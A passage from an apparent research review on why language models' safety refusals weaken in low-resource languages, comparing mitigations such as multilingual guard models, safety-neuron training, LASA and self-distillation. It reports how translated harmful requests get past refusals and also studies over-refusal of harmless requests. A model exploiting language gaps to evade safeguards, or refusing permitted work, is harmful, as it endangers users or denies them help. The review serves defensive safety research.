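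Some responses counted as compliance may also come from a model that did not understand the request. Ivanova counted every response that was not a refusal as compliance, which would include garbled text. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24.7% but the attack success rate was 16%. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

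The internal measurements partly support the view that the information weakens. Harmful and harmless requests were less cleanly separated in Tajik and Bashkir than in Belarusian. But the English-like signal had not disappeared in Tajik or Bashkir. Ivanova had measured the separation at layer 30, while the signal was strongest at layers 20 to 25 in Tajik and 35 to 40 in Bashkir. Measuring at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that is present at other layers. This could affect Oppong and colleagues' retained-signal figures as well as Balani and Panda's results.

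### Differences between models

Whether the information is missing or unused also depends on the model. Aziz and colleagues built a correction based on their harmfulness scores. In Gemma-2-9B, 94% of the failures that remained after the correction were requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen2.5-7B, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model answered anyway.

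In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for a structural reason using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In eight languages, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best identified the language of the request, then measured how similar the directions of the two sets were.

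In the late layers, where the safety features were most informative, the average similarity was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 0.1 in Gemma-2-9B. If a model's signal of harm is mixed up with its signal of the input language, changing the language could also disturb the signal of harm. In the 23-language study, Gemma also refused harmful requests in low-resource languages most often, at 70.3%, compared with 28.8% for Qwen and 32.5% for Llama.

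The link is suggestive at best, since it rests on three models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen themselves but used Google's published ones for Gemma, so some of the difference may come from the autoencoders. None of their eight languages is from the low tier.

The comparison of language pairs gives little support to typological distance as an explanation. In Qwen's late layers, Arabic and Russian shared the most features linked to harmful responses, while Indonesian and Vietnamese shared the most linked to safe ones. In Gemma's middle layers, the closest pair for safe responses was German and Chinese. None of these pairs are close relatives, and two of the three have different scripts. In the late layers of all three models, English shared less with the other languages than they shared with one another, even though they included German, its closest relative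 in the sample.

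## What each explanation implies for mitigation

The explanations suggest different ways to improve refusals outside English. If distance between languages weakens refusals, developers should add safety training in a language similar to the one where refusals fail. If the cause is a shortage of pretraining text in that language, they should add more. If the cause is script or vocabulary, they should change the tokenizer.

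A remedy can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Training on Swahili safety examples should improve Swahili refusals whatever weakened them, so an improvement is weak evidence about the cause. Results are more informative when a remedy works without any data in the target language, or fails where its explanation predicts success.

### Training on representative languages

If safety training carries over between similar languages, a developer could train in one or two well-resourced languages from each group and rely on transfer for the rest. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a guard model this way. It labels text in 100 languages as safe or unsafe after training on safety data in only 13.

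They did not take their groups from a typological database. They machine-translated the requests that Deng and colleagues had collected into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a text encoder pretrained on those languages. Averaging the representations gave one vector $x_i$ for each language. An algorithm called K-means then sorted the languages into eight groups $C_1$ to $C_8$, looking for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from each language to the centre $\mu_k$ of its group:

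$$\text{inertia} = \sum_{k=1}^{8}\sum_{i \in C_k}\|x_i - \mu_k\|^2$$

Bansal and Mishra say they chose eight groups because inertia was highest there. But inertia is highest with a single group and falls as groups are added, so the choice of eight has no clear basis.

The groups reflect everything that affects XLM-R's representations, including grammar, vocabulary, script and the amount of training text. The Indic group, for example, contains both Hindi and Kannada, which belong to unrelated families. Good results would therefore support choosing languages by how a model represents them, which differs from choosing them by typological distance.

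The larger of the two CREST models had an average F1 score of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 low-resource languages that were not in its safety data. Relatedness to the training languages does not explain which of the 11 did best. Icelandic had the lowest score (82.6) and Afrikaans was also below average (84.0), although both are Germanic and the training data included English and German. Javanese scored 86.3 and Georgian, which has no relatives among the 13 training languages, scored 85.0. Bansal and Mishra attribute the Icelandic result to its complex word forms, which the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

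These scores are a weak measure of false alarms. HarmBench, one of the six benchmarks, consists entirely of harmful requests, so a guard model that flagged everything would score 100 on it. XSTest is more demanding because 250 of its 450 requests are harmless. Flagging everything there gives a precision of 200/450 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 61.5. CREST scored 69.8, only moderately better.

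A smaller experiment tested the grouping more directly. Bansal and Mishra trained guard models on Hindi, on Chinese or on both, and tested them in six languages from each language's group:

| Training language | Indic group | East and Southeast Asian group |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training within the group helped by 3.6 points for the Indic languages and 0.8 points for the others. The combination did best in both groups, though it probably had twice as much data.

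The choice of language within a group mattered more. Averaged over 15 Indic languages, the model trained on Hindi scored 85.6, the one trained on Kannada 84.8 and the one trained on Sindhi 78.0. Unlike Kannada, Sindhi is related to Hindi and most of the other large languages of northern India, but Kannada has more resources. Even on Sindhi itself, the Hindi-trained model scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one (86.1 against 85.6). Poor machine translation into Sindhi could be part of the reason, since all the non-English training data was machine-translated.

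Refusal training gives a similar picture. *Who Bridges Safety?* describes an experiment in which Gemma 2 9B learned refusals from English and translated examples, with one language left out each time. The table shows failure rates on MultiJail, the benchmark of 315 requests from Deng and colleagues:

| Language left out | Relative in the training data | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
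| Korean | None | 10.2% | 1.9% | 81% |
| Nepali | Bengali | 13.7% | 2.9% | 79% |
| Hungarian | None | 9.2% | 4.4% | 52% |
| Bengali | Nepali | 13.0% | 7.3% | 44% |
| Afrikaans | English | 4.4% | 2.9% | 36% |

Korean improved most, even though the training data included no related language. In the 44-language experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues, Basque and Georgian also improved without a related language in the training data. Training in a varied set of languages clearly helps languages outside the set, but the evidence that each of them needs a relative in the set is weak.

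### More text or more safety examples

If the data-share explanation is right, adding pretraining text in the target language should help. Developers more often add safety examples in that language, which is cheaper but does not test the explanation, because it trains the missing behaviour directly. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of extra text when they compared Llama 2 with ALMA and found that extra multilingual pretraining did not narrow the gap between high- and low-resource languages.

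The value of safety examples is clearer. *Who Bridges Safety?* compared training on English refusals alone with training on the same refusals plus translations. These are average failure rates on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, a translated version of the 520 requests that Yong and colleagues used:

| Model | Training data | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 3.8% | 12.3% |
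| Gemma 2 9B | English | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | English and translations | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | English and translations | 1.8% | 8.3% |

Training on English data alone produced most of the improvement in Gemma, but it left Qwen3-8B failing on almost a quarter of MultiJail prompts. It is unclear how much English training changed Qwen, because the paper may have swapped two baseline figures. It reports that the untrained model failed on 22.8% of AdvBench-x and 15.2% of MultiJail, but its other results show Qwen doing worse on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x. If the figures were swapped, English training left the MultiJail failure rate practically unchanged.

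Training on translated safety examples can help a low-resource language as much as a better-resourced one. Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate on AdvBench-x fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 19.2% to 0.6% in Korean, a reduction of about 97% in each. Llama 3.1 was evidently good enough at Swahili to learn refusals from Swahili examples. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the older Llama 2 on Kamba, its refusals in Kamba did not improve, so a model may need a minimum amount of pretraining text in a language before safety examples in that language can help.

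The Qwen result needs replication, however. The method trains only selected units of the network, and the result depended heavily on which units were trained. Fine-tuning all of Qwen's weights gave a MultiJail failure rate of 24.5% over a slightly larger set of languages. Training 4,773 of the 5,038 selected units gave 23.5%, while training all of them gave 8.3%. Such a large effect from the remaining 265 units is surprising, and chance differences between training runs could have contributed.

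### A new vocabulary or script

A developer who attributes poor safety transfer to the tokenizer can add whole words from the target language to its vocabulary, or convert text into Latin letters. *Who Bridges Safety?* cites Chinese LLaMA-Alpaca, which adapted Llama with a larger vocabulary, but the purpose was to improve the model's Chinese. It is unclear whether anyone has measured how such a change alone affects refusals.

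The indirect evidence is discouraging. Von Rad and colleagues changed the vocabulary before pretraining and found almost no effect on transfer. Models missed more harmful requests in romanized Bangla than in Bangla script. Bansal and Mishra suggest that a shared script made CREST more consistent in Latin-script languages, but in the larger model, the six unseen Latin-script languages averaged 84.9 and the five with other scripts 84.6.

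The effect of a tokenizer change would also be hard to interpret. New tokens start without useful vectors, so the developer has to train them on more text in the target language. If refusals then improved, either the new vocabulary or the extra text could be the reason. A fair comparison would train a second model on the same text with the old tokenizer.

### Shared safety neurons and pathways

Another approach is to strengthen the parts of a network that several languages already use for refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for these parts by switching off single neurons and measuring how much the model's output representation changed. They defined a neuron as one row or column of an attention weight matrix. For each language, they listed the 3% of neurons in each layer that mattered most for harmful requests, then removed from the list those that also mattered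 most for ordinary requests. Shared safety neurons are those on both a language's list and the English list.

These neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total. Languages that shared more of them with English tended to have lower failure rates. When Zhang and colleagues switched these neurons off in Qwen3-8B, the average MultiJail failure rate outside English rose from 22.1% to 34.0%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 23.1%. Their training method, described earlier, updates only the English safety neurons so that harmful requests in other languages activate more of them.

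*Who Bridges Safety?* adds the links between neurons in neighbouring layers. A link counts as part of a safety pathway if the two neurons tend to be active together on harmful requests but not harmless ones, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. Training along these pathways gave average MultiJail failure rates of 2.3% in Gemma 2 9B and 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3.3% and 5.3% for the neuron method. The pathways run through the feed-forward parts of the network, while the shared neurons are in its attention parts, so neither study has found a single place where refusals are stored.

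The pathway study also derives a condition for English training to help another language. Let $g_{\text{en}}$ and $g_{\text{sw}}$ be the gradients of the English and Swahili refusal losses with respect to the shared weights. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training takes a small step of size $\eta$ the opposite way. If Swahili examples have weight $\alpha$ in the training data, the Swahili loss changes by approximately

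$$\Delta L_{\text{sw}} \approx -\eta\left(g_{\text{sw}} \cdot g_{\text{en}} + \alpha\,\|g_{\text{sw}}\|^2\right)$$

With English data alone, $\alpha$ is 0, so Swahili refusals improve only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Suppose $g_{\text{en}}$ is (1, 0) and $g_{\text{sw}}$ is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so English training makes Swahili refusals worse. Adding Swahili examples with $\alpha$ = 1 adds $\|g_{\text{sw}}\|^2$ = 2, which brings the total to 1, so the Swahili loss falls. The formula holds only for small steps, but it shows how English refusal training could increase failures in other languages, as it did for Gemma in one experiment.

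On the shared pathways, the directions that separated harmful from harmless requests were more similar to the English ones in languages with more pretraining text. This fits the idea that a larger data share affects refusals in these languages partly by aligning their representations with those of English.

### LASA

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a three-step method to try to make refusals depend on the meaning of a request rather than its language.

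They begin by finding the layer where representations depend most on meaning. They group the representations of translated requests in two ways, by meaning and by language, and calculate a silhouette score for each grouping. For a single representation the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. They average $s$ over all the representations and choose the layer where the score for meaning exceeds the score for language by the most. In the seven models they examined, this layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network.

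Next, they train a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the representations at that layer, leaving the model unchanged. Finally, they train the model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier detects a harmful request, the system adds an instruction to refuse in the user's language.

The safety training covered only English, Chinese and Korean. The table compares failure rates in two other languages with the best result from six standard training methods:

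| Model and language | MultiJail: untrained | Best other method | LASA | HarmBench: untrained | Best other method | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 46% | 19% | 8% | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 39% | 9% | 5% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 56% | 44% | 13% | 86% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 27% | 11% | 5% | 52% | 14% | 16% |

LASA helped most in Swahili and had no advantage in Bengali on HarmBench. The rates seem to come from about 100 requests per language, so the 95% interval for Qwen's 13% is roughly 8% to 21%.

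With the classifier at Llama's last layer, the average failure rate was 8.0%, compared with 4.4% for the best standard method. Moving the classifier to the chosen layer lowered the average to between 2.8% and 4.0%, depending on which of three methods was used for the final training step. This is good evidence that the model's middle layers contain information about harm in Swahili that ordinary refusal training does not use.

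The amount of information still depends on how well the model knows the language. Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy in Swahili with Qwen2.5 models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, translated into Swahili. The results fit a curve that rises and then levels off:

$$\text{accuracy} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b \times \text{MMLU}}\right)$$

The fit was very close ($R^2$ = 0.988), but a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit results from a few models. The fitted curve suggests that better Swahili would help a weak model considerably and a strong one only slightly.

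Yang and colleagues tested only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Their method might do worse on harmless requests that look dangerous, where Balani and Panda found that the English signal of harm weakened most.

### Self-distillation

Translating refusals into every language costs money and introduces errors. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoid this by using a model's English behaviour to train its behaviour in other languages. They run the same model in two roles:

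1. The student receives only the request in the target language, such as Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. One of them writes an answer. In the on-policy version it is the student, and in the off-policy version it is the teacher.
4. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

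The loss at each token measures how much the student's probabilities $p_S$ differ from the teacher's $p_T$ over all possible next tokens $v$, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$\text{loss} = w\sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}, \qquad w = \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log 32}\right)\left(1 - p_S(v^*)\right)$$

$H$ measures the teacher's uncertainty among its 32 most likely tokens, and $v^*$ is the most likely of them. The weight is large where the teacher is confident and the student gives $v^*$ a low probability. If the teacher's factor is 0.9 and the student's probability for $v^*$ is 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the student's probability is 0.95, the weight is only 0.045. Qin and colleagues then rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the answer. For on-policy training of Llama 3 8B, the weighting reduced the average MultiJail failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%. The untrained model's rate was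 21.2%, so most of the reduction came from the teacher and student arrangement rather than the weighting.

The English request and the instruction were both important help for the teacher. With only the English request, Llama 3's failure rate was 7.0%, and with only the instruction it was 8.0%. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead resulted in a failure rate of 11.6% and cut Llama 3's accuracy on the MMMLU knowledge exam from 48.2% to 18.6%.

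In on-policy training of Qwen3-8B, English worked slightly better than Chinese as the teacher's language, with an average failure rate of 10.0% versus 11.8%. Either language would do, provided the model already refuses reliably in it, because the training passes that behaviour on to other languages.

### The contrast between Swahili and Javanese

Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The results for two languages outside that set look very different. These are Qwen3-8B's failure rates on MultiJail:

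| Training | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 19.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 35.9% |
| DPO | 94.9% | 23.2% |
| MPO, a method for multilingual safety | 72.4% | 22.9% |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 63.8% | 17.5% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 67.6% | 16.8% |

Both languages are in the low-resource tier, use the Latin alphabet and are unrelated to English, so these factors cannot explain a gap of 75 points.

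The main reason is that Qin and colleagues count invalid answers, those that are irrelevant or do not form a natural sentence, as failures. After off-policy training, invalid answers accounted for 57.1 points of the Swahili failure rate and unsafe answers for only 6.7. Qwen reasoned safely in English but could not write a proper reply in Swahili.

Results for another Qwen model show the effect of this definition. Yang and colleagues had their judge label each answer either safe or unsafe, and found an untrained failure rate of 56% for Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili on MultiJail. Qin and colleagues, who also allowed "invalid", found 99%.

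Ordinary safety training is unlikely to correct this problem, because training a model to refuse in Bengali doesn't teach it to write Swahili. Llama 3 8B gave few invalid answers, and its Swahili failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% after on-policy self-distillation. The same remedy can therefore succeed or fail in a given language, depending on how well the model can use that language.

This doesn't explain why the Qwen models write acceptable Javanese but not Swahili. Javanese is related to Indonesian, which has far more text online and shares many words with it. Swahili has no relative with comparable resources. That would fit the suggestion that distance from the nearest well-resourced language matters, rather than distance from English. All four models that Qin and colleagues tested failed less in Javanese than in Swahili before training. But the models may have answered some Javanese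 requests in Indonesian, and a judge might accept those answers.

### A correction from a few examples

The correction by Aziz and colleagues needs far less data. They calibrate a classifier of the model's internal states with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language, then use its output to trigger refusals. Selectivity, the gap between harmful and harmless refusal rates, was 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two earlier methods.

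A model could not learn what harm looks like in Amharic from so few examples, only where the boundary lies in information it already has. The result therefore supports the view that many failures occur because models don't act on a signal of harm, but it does little to explain why that signal is weaker in some languages.

To fix the errors that remained after the correction, Gemma-2-9B mainly needs better detection of harm, while Qwen2.5-7B needs a stronger push to refuse once the classifier has flagged a request.

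A developer would also need a larger set of requests to check the result. If a classifier detects 29 of 32 harmful requests, or 91%, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 76% to 97%. The check should include harmless requests with alarming words.

### What the remedies cost in each language

Yoon and colleagues found that existing safeguards reduce a model's usefulness more in most languages than in English. Any remedy that makes a model more cautious in Yoruba could widen this gap, so its effect on usefulness needs to be measured in Yoruba.

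English tests can miss them almost completely. Qin and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMMLU after each kind of safety training:

| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 38.5% | 36.4% | 30.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.3% | 25.4% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| DPO | 61.6% | 30.7% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 62.5% | 38.5% | 36.3% | 30.5% |

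DPO reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in English but by 19 points in Swahili and 18 in Yoruba. Random guessing would score 25%, so the lowest scores probably mean the model often failed to choose any of the four options. Accuracy in Bengali, which was in the training data, fell by only 8 points. The size of the drop also depends on the model, since DPO hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in any of these languages.

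This comparison measures general ability, not over-refusal. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that after pathway training, the refusal rate on XSTest fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. If these are shares of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, Qwen refused 14 of them after training, up from 4. XSTest was written in English, so low rates on the original version would not rule out frequent over-refusal in Bengali or Swahili.

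The price of the training data is a smaller concern. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating answers for their experiments at $650 for supervised fine-tuning, $1,200 for preference pairs and nothing for self-distillation. Self-distillation still needs good translations of the requests, and for languages such as Yoruba, paying native speakers to check them may cost more than generating the answers.

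### Choosing a remedy

The right mitigation depends more on how the model responds to requests in a language than on the language's family or script. A developer should begin by sorting the model's responses to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and invalid answers, and by measuring how often it refuses harmless requests.

| Situation | Remedy with the best support | Main uncertainty |
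|---|---|---|
| The model writes the language well but answers harmful requests, and only a few examples are available | Calibrate a harm classifier with examples from the language, as Aziz and colleagues did | Harmless requests that look dangerous |
| The developer can retrain the model and has translated requests but no good answers | Self-distillation from a language with reliable refusals | Over-refusal in the target language |
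| The developer has good safety examples in the language | Add them to the English data, with harmless requests alongside | Loss of general ability in languages left out |
| The model must cover many languages, most without safety data | Train on a varied set of well-resourced languages, or use LASA | Languages the model barely knows |
| The developer cannot change the chat model | A multilingual guard model such as CREST | False alarms, and text written by native speakers |
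| The model's answers are mostly incoherent | More text in the language or a different base model; safety training alone will not be enough | How much text the model needs |
| The tokenizer splits the language into very small pieces | No remedy with direct safety evidence; compare a new vocabulary with the old one on the same added text | Whether refusals would improve at all |
| The model refuses harmful and harmless requests alike | Recalibrate with harmless examples from the language before adding more refusals | Whether answers to harmless requests become useful as well as more frequent |
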